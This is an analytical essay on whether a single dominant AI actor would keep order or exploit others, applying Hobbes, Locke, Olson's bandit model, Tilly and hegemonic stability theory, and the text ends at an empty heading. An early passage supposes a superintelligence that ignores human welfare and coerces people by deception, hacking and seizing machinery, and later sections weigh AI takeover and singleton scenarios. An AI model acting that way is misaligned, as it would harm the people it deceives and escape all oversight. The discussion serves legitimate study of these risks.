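# Whether one dominant AI actor would provide security, and whether rivalry would produce one

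## The question and the terms it uses

AI capabilities are concentrated when one actor holds most of the most capable AI systems, or most of the means to build and run them. The actor could be a company, a government or an AI system pursuing its own goals. Enough concentration would produce a dominant actor, meaning one that no rival or coalition of rivals can effectively constrain. Economists, political theorists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether such an actor would keep the peace for everyone, extract resources from everyone else, or do some of both. They also disagree about how an actor would become dominant, and in particular whether rivalry between several strong actors would wear them down until one took over.

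These two questions need separate answers, because how an actor gains power does not by itself determine how it will rule. Rivals might ruin a resource they share and fight over what is left, and the sole survivor might then keep order fairly well because a working population is worth more to it than a ruined one. A firm might also win by selling a better product for twenty years, then turn on its customers once they have nowhere else to go. Showing that AI rivalry is ruinous therefore does not establish that the winner would be a tyrant, nor does showing that a winner would keep order give a reason to expect one. The questions are not fully separate, since a ruler who won by fighting and expects another challenger soon has less reason to look after what it holds. But that incentive depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power, and a peaceful winner can be insecure too.

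### Three kinds of dominant actor

A firm that held most AI capability would have the ordinary powers of a monopolist. It could raise prices, cut off a customer whose business it wanted for itself, or impose terms that customers could not refuse because all their competitors used the same systems. But it would have no police force and would rely on a state's courts to collect its debts, and the state could fine it, break it up or nationalise it. The firm would become dominant in the full sense only if its systems prevented the state from controlling it, perhaps by overcoming the state's computer defences or by making the government too dependent on them to act.

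A state already has soldiers, prisons and a tax office, so it can take resources openly and declare that lawful. AI would let it watch and administer more people with fewer officials, and give it something to threaten other states with.

The hardest case to picture is one in which the dominant actor is an AI system. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, describes a simple version. He imagines a superintelligence (an AI system whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans in nearly every field) that gives human welfare no weight at all. If it wants to make paperclips, for example, it needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from the people who own it. It doesn't have to be malicious to steal. Such a system could coerce people by deceiving them, breaking into their computers or seizing control of machinery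 they depend on, and it would not answer to shareholders or voters.

In practice the three overlap, since an AI system runs on some firm's computers in some state's territory. The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), points out that European kings could not fight wars without the private armies of great lords, who were also their most likely rivals. A government that relied on one company's AI for its defence might likewise be depending on a rival, and an outsider might struggle to say whether the government or the company was dominant.

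### Public goods, common pools, exit and order

A public good is a benefit that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for the neighbour who refused to pay as well as for those who paid. People would therefore usually prefer that someone else provide public goods.

A common pool is a resource that several actors draw on, where each one's use leaves less for the others. The hot-water tank in a shared house is an example. The first person to shower has little reason to be quick, so the last gets cold water. Over-exploitation means taking more from a common pool than the amount that gives the takers their highest joint return. People supply too little of a public good and take too much from a common pool, but a single ruler could in principle fix both problems by making everyone pay for the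 lamp and rationing the hot water.

Exit is the ability of users, workers or citizens to leave one actor for a rival. People who can leave don't have to persuade the actor to change. With AI, exit might mean switching supplier, emigrating, or running an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each of these is possible only if an alternative exists.

Order means protection from violence, theft and catastrophic accident, including any caused by whoever provides the protection. A shopkeeper has order when she can lock up at night, find her stock still there in the morning, and not have to bribe the local constable. A ruler might see order even where constables demand bribes, but the people who have to pay them don't experience it as security. Similarly, an AI firm that stopped every competitor from releasing a dangerous system would remove one source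 of catastrophe, but the firm itself might still cause one.

In *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), the English philosopher Locke distinguishes protection from other subjects from protection against the ruler. He grants that even under an absolute monarch, subjects have laws and judges to settle their quarrels and restrain violence among them. He doubts that the monarch provides these out of love, since any owner who lives off his animals' labour keeps them from hurting each other. But the subjects have no recourse against the monarch, because he is judge in his own case. Locke thinks this leaves them worse off than people with no government, who may at least defend themselves. He writes that people who accept this arrangement guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions." A low crime rate alone therefore can't show whether a ruler supplies order.

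### Two accounts of why rulers exist

Locke was arguing against a view that Thomas Hobbes had put most starkly four decades earlier, in *Leviathan* (1651). On the contractual account, people accept a ruler to escape the insecurity of living without one. Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* in the Standard Ebooks edition, starts from the premise that people are near enough equal in strength that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a plot or by joining with others. Because their abilities are equal, people have equal hope of getting what they want, so when two people want a thing that only one can have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must then expect others to come in force and take it.

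Hobbes argues that because nobody can trust anybody, the most reasonable way to be safe is to strike first and keep mastering others until no remaining power could pose a danger. Even people without greed must expand, because some people conquer for pleasure and those who only defend against them will not last long. Hobbes calls the resulting condition war even when no one is fighting, just as a spell of bad weather includes the time between showers. The economic damage comes from the expectation of attack, which leaves no place for industry "because the fruit thereof is uncertain."

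*Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, chapter 17 in the same Standard Ebooks text, argues that people can be secure only if they all hand all their power to one person or one assembly. Promises protect nobody unless force backs them. A small alliance is not enough, because a slightly larger one can beat it. A large crowd without a single direction works against itself, and its members fight each other again once their common enemy has gone. Under Hobbes's remedy, people agree with each other to give up the right to govern themselves, each on condition that the rest do the same.

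Hobbes recognises two routes to sovereignty, agreement and force, and in chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* (also from Standard Ebooks), he treats them as nearly the same. People choose a ruler because they fear one another, and submit to a conqueror because they fear him. The ruler has the same rights in both cases, so even subjects who never chose him can neither accuse nor punish him. Hobbes admits that such power may have evil consequences but replies that perpetual war is worse. He adds that anyone who wants to limit the ruler needs a stronger power to do it, and that power becomes a greater ruler. Locke's solution is a known law and a judge to whom everyone, including the prince, must answer. It is unclear whether anything could make a dominant AI actor answer to such a judge, because the definition of dominance rules out the obvious candidates.

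Hobbes also thought that some armed rivals could avoid misery without a common master, a point that people who borrow his argument tend to leave out. In chapter 13, he observes that kings have never left the state of war with each other and face one another like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies. Yet this does not produce the misery of lawless individuals, because each king protects the industry of his own subjects. Anyone who applies Hobbes's argument to states or firms competing over AI has to explain why they resemble his unprotected individuals more than his kings.

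The rival, predatory account has no agreement in it. The strongest predator settles down among its victims, and what it sets up becomes the government. The economist Mancur Olson argues for this in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), and his objection to social contracts is mostly arithmetic. Someone who helps to establish peace bears the whole cost of helping and receives only a share of the benefit. Suppose the effort costs one person £100 and produces £100,000 of benefit, spread evenly. In a band of 50 people, the helper gets back £2,000 and gladly makes the effort. In a society of a million, the helper gets back ten pence. Small bands can therefore keep peace by consent, as Olson says anthropologists find that they do, and large populations cannot. He adds that nobody has ever found a large society that obtained order through an agreement among its members. Governments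 come instead from whoever can organise the most violence and discovers that regular taxes yield more than raids, which is the core of Olson's theory of roving and stationary bandits. (Olson himself disliked the phrase "predatory state": he thought a settled ruler closer to a rancher than to a wolf. The label fits the origin of such rule better than its conduct.)

Tilly reaches a similar conclusion by comparing governments to organised crime. He defines a racketeer as someone who produces a danger and also charges for protection against it, whereas a legitimate protector shields people from dangers it does not control. He thinks many governments are racketeers because they have invented or provoked the threats they charge for protection against. He also borrows a way of accounting for protection from the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince can hold off enemies and control his subjects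 for 50 million pounds, and collects 75 million in taxes, the surplus of 25 million is tribute. The size of the tribute depends on who owns the protector. Citizens who owned their government would push both tribute and costs down. A self-interested monarch would push tribute up. Managers who owned it would also charge a high price, and would raise costs by paying themselves well. One could ask who owns an AI company that offered to keep everyone safe, and whether it produces the dangers itself.

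Tilly says his essay offers few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is more useful for classifying cases than as proof. He also claims that popular resistance forced European rulers to grant protection and accept limits on their own power. This suggests that the security of the ruled came partly from having some means of resisting.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to if the contract account is meant to justify rule and the predatory account to describe how it arose. Hobbes dismisses the objection that subjects have seldom acknowledged absolute sovereign power in practice; if people everywhere built their houses on sand, he says, it would not follow that they should. The accounts still raise different questions about a dominant AI actor. A contractarian would ask who authorised it and on what terms, while someone who holds the predatory view would ask what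 it gains from people being alive and productive.

### The same two accounts in the debate about AI

Writers on AI have drawn on both Hobbes and Locke. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a study of national AI programmes that discusses India at length, reads Hobbes as pointing towards state control of AI and Locke as pointing towards regulation by an accountable government for national purposes. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a contract between humans and AI systems, with rights and obligations on both sides, as the alternative to freezing development or trying to contain the systems. It concedes that the only absolute guarantee against being destroyed by a superintelligence is never to build one. Hobbes's remark about promises without a sword applies to this contract, because it is hard to see who would enforce it if the AI party were stronger than everyone else combined.

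*Artificial Leviathan* (2024) describes a simulation in which AI agents built on language models can rob one another, and a robbery can end with one agent agreeing to obey another. The simulation records each such agreement as a "social contract", and the state of nature ends when every agent answers, directly or through a chain of superiors, to a single sovereign. The agents did end up under a single sovereign. But a promise of obedience made during a robbery is Hobbes's second route, submission to the person one fears, and the result fits Olson's account as well as Hobbes's. The models' training text also very likely included *Leviathan*, which makes the resemblance to Hobbes's account less surprising.

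Thompson applies the predatory account to superintelligence. He assumes a system that is acquisitive and stronger than humanity, and argues that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor escape it, and the system pursues only short-run gains. Many AI safety researchers would reply that great power and the wrong goals are enough to produce that outcome.

These disputes have produced four positions. Some hold that a single dominant actor would keep order because it would profit from the safety and output of the people under it. Others argue that an actor with sufficiently capable AI would not need those people, and so would lose its reason to protect them. On how dominance arises, some expect rivals to over-exploit what they share until one of them takes over. Others expect that several actors could keep order among themselves without a dominant one.

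## Olson's theory of roving and stationary bandits

The argument that a dominant actor would keep order because it profits from the people under it comes mainly from Olson. He developed it for kings, warlords and dictators, so his dominant actor is a ruler with an army and a tax office, which is closer to a state than to a firm or an AI system. His 1993 essay makes the argument in words, and McGuire and Olson (1996) present it mathematically in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*.

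### Why a bandit settles down

Olson started from a remark he had read as a student, by a monarchist in a poor village in southern Italy. The monarchist thought a king was the best ruler because he owns the country and will fix its problems, as a homeowner fixes faulty wiring. Olson was a convinced democrat, but he could not deny that an owner has a reason to keep his property productive.

Olson found a use for the remark much later, while reading about China. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of the country. Each had conquered a territory with an armed band, taxed its people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits, and he defeated the sizeable force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits. Olson found this odd at first, because a warlord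 keeps robbing the same people every year, whereas a roving bandit leaves after robbing them.

Olson's explanation begins with many bands roaming the same countryside. A band that left a farmer half his grain would gain nothing, because another band would take the rest, so each band takes all it can find. Farmers who expect to lose their harvest have little reason to plant, which leaves little for the bands to take.

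Now suppose one leader seizes the district and keeps the other bands out. Whatever he leaves with the farmers this year helps to produce a harvest that he alone will tax next year, so he now gains by taking less. If he takes a fixed share and people trust him to stop there, they will plant, save and build, because they keep the rest. Anyone else who robs or kills them shrinks his tax base, so he hunts thieves and forbids murder. He will also pay for a road or a flood wall if it raises taxable income enough. Olson calls this "the first blessing of the invisible hand", after Adam Smith's image of selfish people who serve the public without meaning to.

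How much a ruler spends on public goods depends on the size of his stake in national income. Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest when it is large enough that harming the population also harms the ruler. Suppose taxes bring a ruler one third of any rise in national income. He will spend on public goods until the last pound he spends raises national income by only three pounds, since his third of that equals the pound he spent. A ruler whose share was a tenth would stop when the return fell to ten pounds, and would leave many more useful public goods unfunded.

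The same self-interest determines how heavily a king taxes. Olson thinks the village monarchist was wrong to liken a king to the owner of one house. A king is more like the owner of every house, field and worker in the country, and he charges a monopolist's price for all of it. He raises taxes until a further rise would shrink output so much that he would collect less. Olson says that the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the later Roman emperors all taxed at about this limit or beyond it, though he gives no figures. He thinks autocrats spend the money mainly on armies, prestige and more territory rather than on palaces, and he gives the Soviet Union as an example.

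### The model in two steps

The mathematics needs only two curves. The first, Y(G), is potential output: what the population would produce if taxes discouraged nobody, given that the ruler spends G on public goods such as courts and protection from theft. The second, r(t), is the fraction of potential output that people actually produce when the tax rate is t. It falls as t rises, because people put less effort into earning what they will not keep. Actual output is therefore r(t)·Y(G), and tax revenue is t·r(t)·Y(G). As McGuire (2002), in *Failures in Governance*, restates the model, a purely selfish ruler maximises what is left after he has paid for the public goods:

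t·r(t)·Y(G) − G

He can set the tax rate first, because the t that maximises t·r(t) gives him the most revenue whatever he spends. He then raises spending until one more unit brings in one more unit of revenue, which happens when t·r(t)·Y'(G) = 1. Y'(G) is the extra potential output from one more unit of public goods.

If a government could raise money without discouraging production, the best level of spending for society would be where Y'(G) = 1, so that the last unit spent produces one unit of output. The ruler spends less than that because he pays the full cost of each public good but collects only part of the benefit. He therefore turns down projects whose return is above 1 but too low to repay him.

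The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. If r(t) = 1 − t and Y = 40√G, then t(1 − t) is highest at a tax rate of 50%, where it equals one quarter, and revenue is 10√G. The last unit of spending adds 5/√G to revenue, which equals 1 when G is 25. Potential output is then 200, and the tax cuts actual output to 100. The ruler collects 50, spends 25 and keeps 25, and his subjects keep 50. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) uses curves of the same shape, and its autocrat also taxes at 50%.

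| Who governs | Tax rate | Public goods | Output | Ruler's net take | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rover who takes everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A stationary bandit | 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| A government that taxes only to pay for public goods | 25% | 56.25 | 225 | 0 | 168.75 |
| An ideal government whose taxes discourage nobody | none on income | 400 | 800 | 0 | 400 |

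The roving bandit gets nothing because nobody works for a return of zero. By settling down, the bandit gains 25 and his subjects gain 50, so in this example they get two thirds of the benefit. The ideal level of spending, 400, is too strict a standard for him, because no real government can tax without discouraging some work. A government that cared only about its citizens, and had to use the same income tax, would spend 56.25. The bandit still supplies less than half the public goods that this government would, and his subjects keep less than a third of what they would under it.

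He also supplies only public goods that raise output. Azfar and McGuire note that G leaves out those that people simply enjoy. Order in the full sense includes protecting people too old to work. A ruler who followed these rules would guard a grain market, but he would have no reason to protect those people unless neglecting them made others less productive.

The finding that autocrats supply too little public investment may not hold if people can choose how much to work. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, points out that the original model holds the amount of labour fixed. When labour can vary, an autocrat may provide more public investment than a benevolent government would, because his heavy taxes shrink his tax base and he invests to win some of it back. The extra investment would not mean that his subjects were better off, since it repairs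 damage that his own taxes did.

### Why tenure matters

None of this covers outright confiscation, which Azfar and McGuire exclude by assuming either that the ruler looks indefinitely far ahead or that there are no capital goods to seize. Olson therefore makes the argument about tenure separately, in words rather than equations. A ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax he expects to collect from it while in power.

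Suppose a ruler can either seize a mill worth 100 or leave it alone and collect 10 a year in tax. He seizes it if he expects to rule for six years, because the tax would total only 60, and spares it if he expects to rule for fifteen, because the tax would total 150. The dividing line is ten years if he values future payments as much as present ones, but most people value them less. Economists describe this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one year later is worth now. Even a ruler certain of ruling for ever would seize the mill if he were too impatient. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 10 at the end of every year for ever is worth only 90 to him today.

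A ruler with a short time horizon can also raise money by repudiating his debts, printing money and no longer enforcing long-term contracts. Olson says the historical examples are almost countless. A ruler with no reason to care about future output has the same incentives as a roving bandit and becomes one. War can have this effect even on a ruler who is confident of surviving, because he has little reason to spare any district if he doesn't know which ones he will still hold next year. Olson observes that the earliest states arose mainly where deserts, mountains or coasts enclosed the farmland, which made a territory easier to hold.

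Subjects also have to believe that the ruler is patient. If they trusted a promise never to confiscate their property, they would invest more and pay him more tax. But no judge can enforce that promise, because a judge who could overrule the ruler would end his absolute power. So even if he intends to wait fifteen years, his subjects may not build the mill.

Succession creates a similar difficulty. Any institution strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove the present one, so an absolute ruler cannot allow it to exist, and nobody can be sure what will follow his death. Olson thinks this helps to explain why hereditary monarchy lasted so long, although a king's son is almost never the best candidate. An agreed heir makes a crisis less likely and gives the king a reason to care about the decades after his death. Subjects may well be sincere when they wish the king a long life.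 Even so, Olson expects that autocracies will rarely perform well economically for more than a generation.

### Majorities, and why Olson preferred democracy

An autocrat in the model lives entirely on taxes. The members of a ruling majority also earn wages and profits, so they lose both tax revenue and earnings when taxes discourage work. In Olson's simple example, the revenue-maximising tax rate is one third and the majority earns a third of the national income. At that rate, the last dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars. The autocrat loses a third of that, or one dollar, in tax receipts and breaks even. The majority loses the same dollar in tax receipts and another dollar in earnings, so it would do better with a lower rate. Olson gives both kinds of ruler the same selfish motives, so they prefer different rates only because their income comes from different sources.

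McGuire and Olson prove that a majority which earns enough of society's income will tax only to pay for public goods and redistribute nothing to itself. It will supply the same level of public goods that a government of the whole people would choose. They say such a majority has a super-encompassing interest. In the example above, a group that earned a fifth of market income would tax at 37.5%, spend about 39 on public goods and transfer about 20 to itself. A group that earned a third or more would tax at 25% and spend 56.25 on public goods, as would a government with no interest in redistribution. The threshold of one third comes from the invented curves, and different curves would change it. The ruling group needs no goodwill towards outsiders, because it would lose more than it gained by taking their income for itself.

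This depends on the rulers paying the same tax rate as everyone else and sharing the same public goods. In a 2002 chapter, McGuire drops both assumptions and imagines a home population that governs a separate "colony" inside its borders. The home government represents its own people perfectly, but it taxes the colony at the revenue-maximising rate and spends on it only what a selfish dictator would. A democratic state that came to dominate others might behave the same way, since most people under its power would not be its voters.

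Olson says it would be wrong to conclude that democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has little reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society a hundred times what its members gain.

Olson's stronger reason for preferring democracy is that it protects property for longer, even though elected leaders often expect less time in office than a dictator does, which ought to make them worse rulers. A democracy survives only if those in office obey the law when it requires them to leave, and if their opponents' speech and property are safe. That takes independent courts, which also protect mills and long-term loans. People in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. Olson claims that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has ever respected its subjects' property,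 and that fast growth under a capable dictator lasts for one or two reigns at most.

Azfar and McGuire ask whether a democratic government under a stationary bandit could do some good, for instance if a dictator let a province tax itself and spend the money on its own people. They find that the province would choose to do nothing. In their example, one more percentage point of tax would raise about 1 for public goods, which would add about 1 to what people keep, but the tax itself would cost them about 2 because the dictator has already pushed taxes so high. This might not hold if the province were much better than the dictator at producing public goods. Otherwise, a dictator can allow local democracy and take credit for it abroad at little risk.

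Olson did not expect unhappy subjects to overthrow a stationary bandit either, for the same reason that he doubted large populations could agree on a social contract. People who do overthrow an autocrat usually take his place. He argues that democracy arises on its own where no leader can defeat all the others and the rival groups are too intermingled to form separate small autocracies. His main example is England after 1689. The civil wars had produced no lasting winner, and the factions that had united against the Stuart kings preferred a parliament and independent judges to the risk of being ruled by one another. Olson therefore ranks a dominant ruler well above anarchy but below a government that arose because nobody could dominate. Citing him in favour of a single dominant AI actor leaves out the second comparison.

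### What the theory assumes

A stationary bandit treats people tolerably only under certain conditions. Olson states some of them himself, and others are assumptions of the model.

1. The ruler has a secure monopoly of theft. If others can rob the same people, they will take whatever he leaves. The model also lets him hold power for nothing: McGuire's 2015 paper says explicitly that the ruler spends nothing on staying in office. A ruler who feared revolt might refuse to build a profitable road because rebels could march along it.

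2. He has a long horizon. He must expect to rule for a long time, care about revenue that arrives late, and persuade his subjects of both.

3. His subjects are productive, and they produce less when he takes more. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers have little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because a captive's surplus would not cover the cost of guarding him. If people can't respond to taxation, the ruler's restraint disappears even when they are very productive. Suppose that in the example output stayed the same however heavily he taxed. He would spend the ideal 400 on public goods, collect all 800 of output and leave his subjects with nothing.

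4. He wants revenue. Olson admits that pure self-interest is a caricature of human motives, but the argument needs the ruler to want something that a living, working population supplies. A conqueror who wanted the land empty would have no reason to count the lost taxes.

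## The case that one dominant actor would supply order

Olson's ruler protects people because he taxes them. People who want a dominant AI actor to keep the world safe usually argue instead that some dangers threaten everyone at once, and that an actor with a large enough stake in the world would gain by removing them even if nobody else contributed. They generally have in mind a state or an alliance of states, most often the United States and its allies.

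### Dangers that one person could cause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual name for a world under a single dominant actor. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a worldwide dictatorship or a superintelligence that nobody could resist. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races and deal with dangers that separate states would neglect. He doesn't claim that it would be good, and if it goes wrong, the whole civilisation does too.

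His argument for why the world might need one came later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them. Because some of them would be willing to die, the threat of punishment would not be enough, and the police would have to stop every one of them beforehand.

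Bostrom thinks present-day governments could not do this, because they can't watch people closely enough and have no reliable way to make one another act. Even if every country but one policed its residents perfectly, people in the remaining country could still destroy cities elsewhere. To illustrate what prevention might take, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI screening the recordings and officers investigating anything suspicious. He admits that such a system could help a tyrant. He leaves open who would run it, and states could in principle set up the enforcing body by treaty.

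A related argument, common on AI safety forums, concerns weapons that are easier to use than to stop. If advanced AI can design such weapons, and the cost of training an AI system of a given ability keeps falling, a government that waits will eventually have to watch everyone who owns a modest data centre. It would do better to restrict the technology while only a few actors can afford it, but to do that it must be strong enough to inspect everyone else and shut down their projects.

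Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a one in a thousand chance of using the weapon in a given year, independently of the others. With a thousand owners, the chance that somebody uses it is about 63% a year. With two owners it is 0.2%, and with one it is 0.1%. Nearly all the reduction in risk comes from getting down to a few owners, so this is a much better argument for a small group of owners than for a single dominant actor. Some who make this argument expect the American and Chinese governments to hold the technology jointly.

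The argument also assumes that attackers will beat defenders, which may be true of only some weapons. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than computer attacks, because the attacker has a strong advantage. In computer security, AI has already helped defenders. Anthropic reports in *2028*, a May 2026 paper on competition with China, that the makers of the Firefox browser used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

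### The argument for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for American dominance in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owners a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He therefore wants an alliance of democracies to stay well ahead, and the United States to "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". A lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would also let a country pause for some months to repair a dangerous system. His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which other countries received help with civilian nuclear technology in return for not building bombs, in an arrangement backed by American military power.

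Amodei made a similar argument about chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, the world would be bipolar, with two powers that had such AI. He doubted that the balance would last, because China could probably direct more talent and industry towards military uses. If American export controls kept the chips from China, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while. And because AI can help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He adds in a footnote that he wants only to keep authoritarian states from military dominance, not to deny anyone the medical and economic benefits of AI.

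So Amodei was arguing mainly about who should lead. He thought a world led by China would be worse, which could be true even if an American-led world were not especially orderly.

His position has since changed in some respects. He still wants democracies to stay ahead, and Anthropic said in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. But the company also warned against picturing a race with a finish line, after which one side has won for good. In June, Amodei proposed a coalition of sovereign democracies that would gradually admit other countries and, ideally, the whole world. In the same essay he worried that AI could not safely be entrusted in full to either governments or companies. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted companies to slow down, though according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps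 to pace AI development*, he insisted that China must not overtake as a result. He has become more worried about speed and about unchecked power at home, without giving up the idea that one side should lead. (Anthropic also sells AI and would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, as The Decoder reports.)

### Why a dominant actor might pay for everyone's safety

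In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger explained why a strong country might look after others. He thought the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because no country steadied the world economy by continuing to buy other countries' goods, lending abroad when times were bad, and lending to banks in a panic. Britain had done this before the First World War but could no longer afford to, and the United States had the money but was unwilling. Each country protected itself, and most ended up poorer.

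The political scientist Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 protected trade and property abroad because they profited from the resulting order. Political scientists call this hegemonic stability theory. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the rules for the others. Gilpin didn't expect any hegemon to last, because the cost of protecting the order rises and rivals copy the technology that made the leader rich. A great war has usually decided who sets the next rules.

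The mechanism behind this argument comes from Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). An actor will pay for a public good alone if its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. Suppose a safeguard, such as a system that checks synthetic DNA orders so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus, costs 10 and benefits the world by 40. If five equal actors share the benefit, each gains 8. Any one of them that paid alone would lose 2, so none does, and the world forgoes a net gain of 30.

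Now suppose one actor receives half the benefit. It gains 20, pays 10 and comes out 10 ahead, while the others share the remaining 20 without paying. The actor has reason to pay even if it doesn't care about the others. In this example, anyone with more than a quarter of the benefit would pay. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would be close to that threshold if the benefit were proportional to output.

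Whether a dominant actor would supply order depends on how large a stake it has in that order, and a large share of AI capability does not guarantee a large stake. A company could own nearly all the best AI systems and still receive only a small part of the world's gain from preventing a pandemic. A court could raise the company's stake by making it pay for the damage its systems cause, but a fully dominant company could ignore the court. The argument therefore fits a large state better than a company. An AI system's stake would depend on its goals and on whether it needed people for anything.

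### What the dominant actor could withhold

Preventing an engineered pandemic fits the mechanism well, because it protects everyone, including people in hostile countries. Ending a race fits too. If the leader were so far ahead that its rivals gave up, nobody would need to skip safety tests to keep pace, and the lower risk of a catastrophic accident would benefit everyone. But the leader would still have to use its lead to work on safety, and it might prefer to get further ahead.

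Policing dangerous AI development is a less clear case. Closing a laboratory that was about to lose control of its system would protect everyone, including the people who worked there, but the leader could also close a laboratory that was merely a competitor, which would protect only the leader's profits. Outsiders might be unable to tell the difference, since the evidence would probably be secret.

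The leader could keep many other benefits for its friends. It could refuse to sell outsiders chips, AI-designed medicines or access to its models, and it could deny them military protection. It could also withhold some of the benefits of computer security. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anyone who used Firefox gained from the bugs the model helped to fix, but an organisation with its own software and no access to the model had to find its bugs without it.

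Amodei's proposed coalition relies on benefits that can be withheld. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another with AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Governments might well accept safety rules to get the chips. But hegemonic stability theory does not predict that a dominant actor will share what it can withhold. Such an actor may share for a price, to win allies, or out of goodwill, but in each case it could stop once it no longer needed the allies.

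### The American nuclear monopoly

Aschenbrenner's nuclear precedent includes an actual monopoly whose results can be checked. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity worldwide, starting with the uranium mines, and would send inspectors everywhere. Countries that cheated would face punishment, and none could use a Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls began, and neither side would go first. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland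 abstaining, but it went no further because it could not work without Soviet consent.

The United States, which then had a monopoly on the bomb, offered to set up a system of order but could not get it accepted. The mechanism explains why it didn't then impose one. Stopping the Soviet bomb would have greatly benefited the United States, but it would probably have meant war with an army that could overrun much of western Europe, and in mid-1946 the Americans had only about nine bombs. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, but President Truman never tried it. The monopoly also didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

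The Americans also withheld the technology from Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped build the bomb. A law that Congress passed in 1946 cut Britain off from further nuclear information. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

The bargain that Aschenbrenner admires came after all this. President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power in 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost twenty years after the American monopoly ended. By then the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and wanted to keep newcomers out as much as the United States did, and the two rivals made the treaty work.

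Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would be far more useful than nine bombs. It might find and disable a rival's project without a war. The leader's advantage might also grow as AI built better AI, whereas the American nuclear lead shrank as soon as other countries learned to make bombs. He may be right, but his case then rests on a prediction about superintelligence, with little support from the history of the bomb.

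### Coercion and small groups

The political scientist Duncan Snidal criticized the theory itself in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). One of his objections is that an actor rich enough to pay for everyone is usually strong enough to make the others contribute. In the example, the dominant actor pays 10, gains 20 and lets the others enjoy their 20 for free. If it charged them 16, it would come out 26 ahead and they would keep 4, which is still better for them than having no safeguard.

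But it could charge them more than 20. At 25, they would be 5 worse off than without the safeguard, and they might still pay because refusing would be more dangerous. Tilly would call the surplus tribute.

A defender can reply that governments fund courts and sewers through compulsory payment, and Snidal accepts that a coercive hegemon may leave the others better off. Threats also take resources to keep up, so a leader may find it easier to let its followers gain something. That gives it a reason to limit the payments it demands, as long as the followers could make trouble. Followers of a fully dominant actor couldn't, so it would have little reason for restraint when they most needed it.

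Snidal also objects that the theory assumes a group of middling powers can't organise anything. If two of the five equal actors in the earlier example split the cost, each pays 5, gains 8 and ends up 3 ahead. As long as nobody else would step in, neither can quit without losing the safeguard. Snidal even thinks that cooperation may improve as a hegemon declines, because the others can no longer leave the work to it.

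The natural reply comes from Kindleberger's history of the 1930s, when several governments might have acted together but each looked after itself. The example shows why, since the three actors that contribute nothing gain 8 each, more than the 3 that each contributor gains, so everyone would rather be one of the three. A pair may still form if its members can see what each other contributes and expect to deal with each other for years. The world then doesn't need a dominant actor for this particular safeguard, although one might still supply it faster.

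### Whether other states would push back

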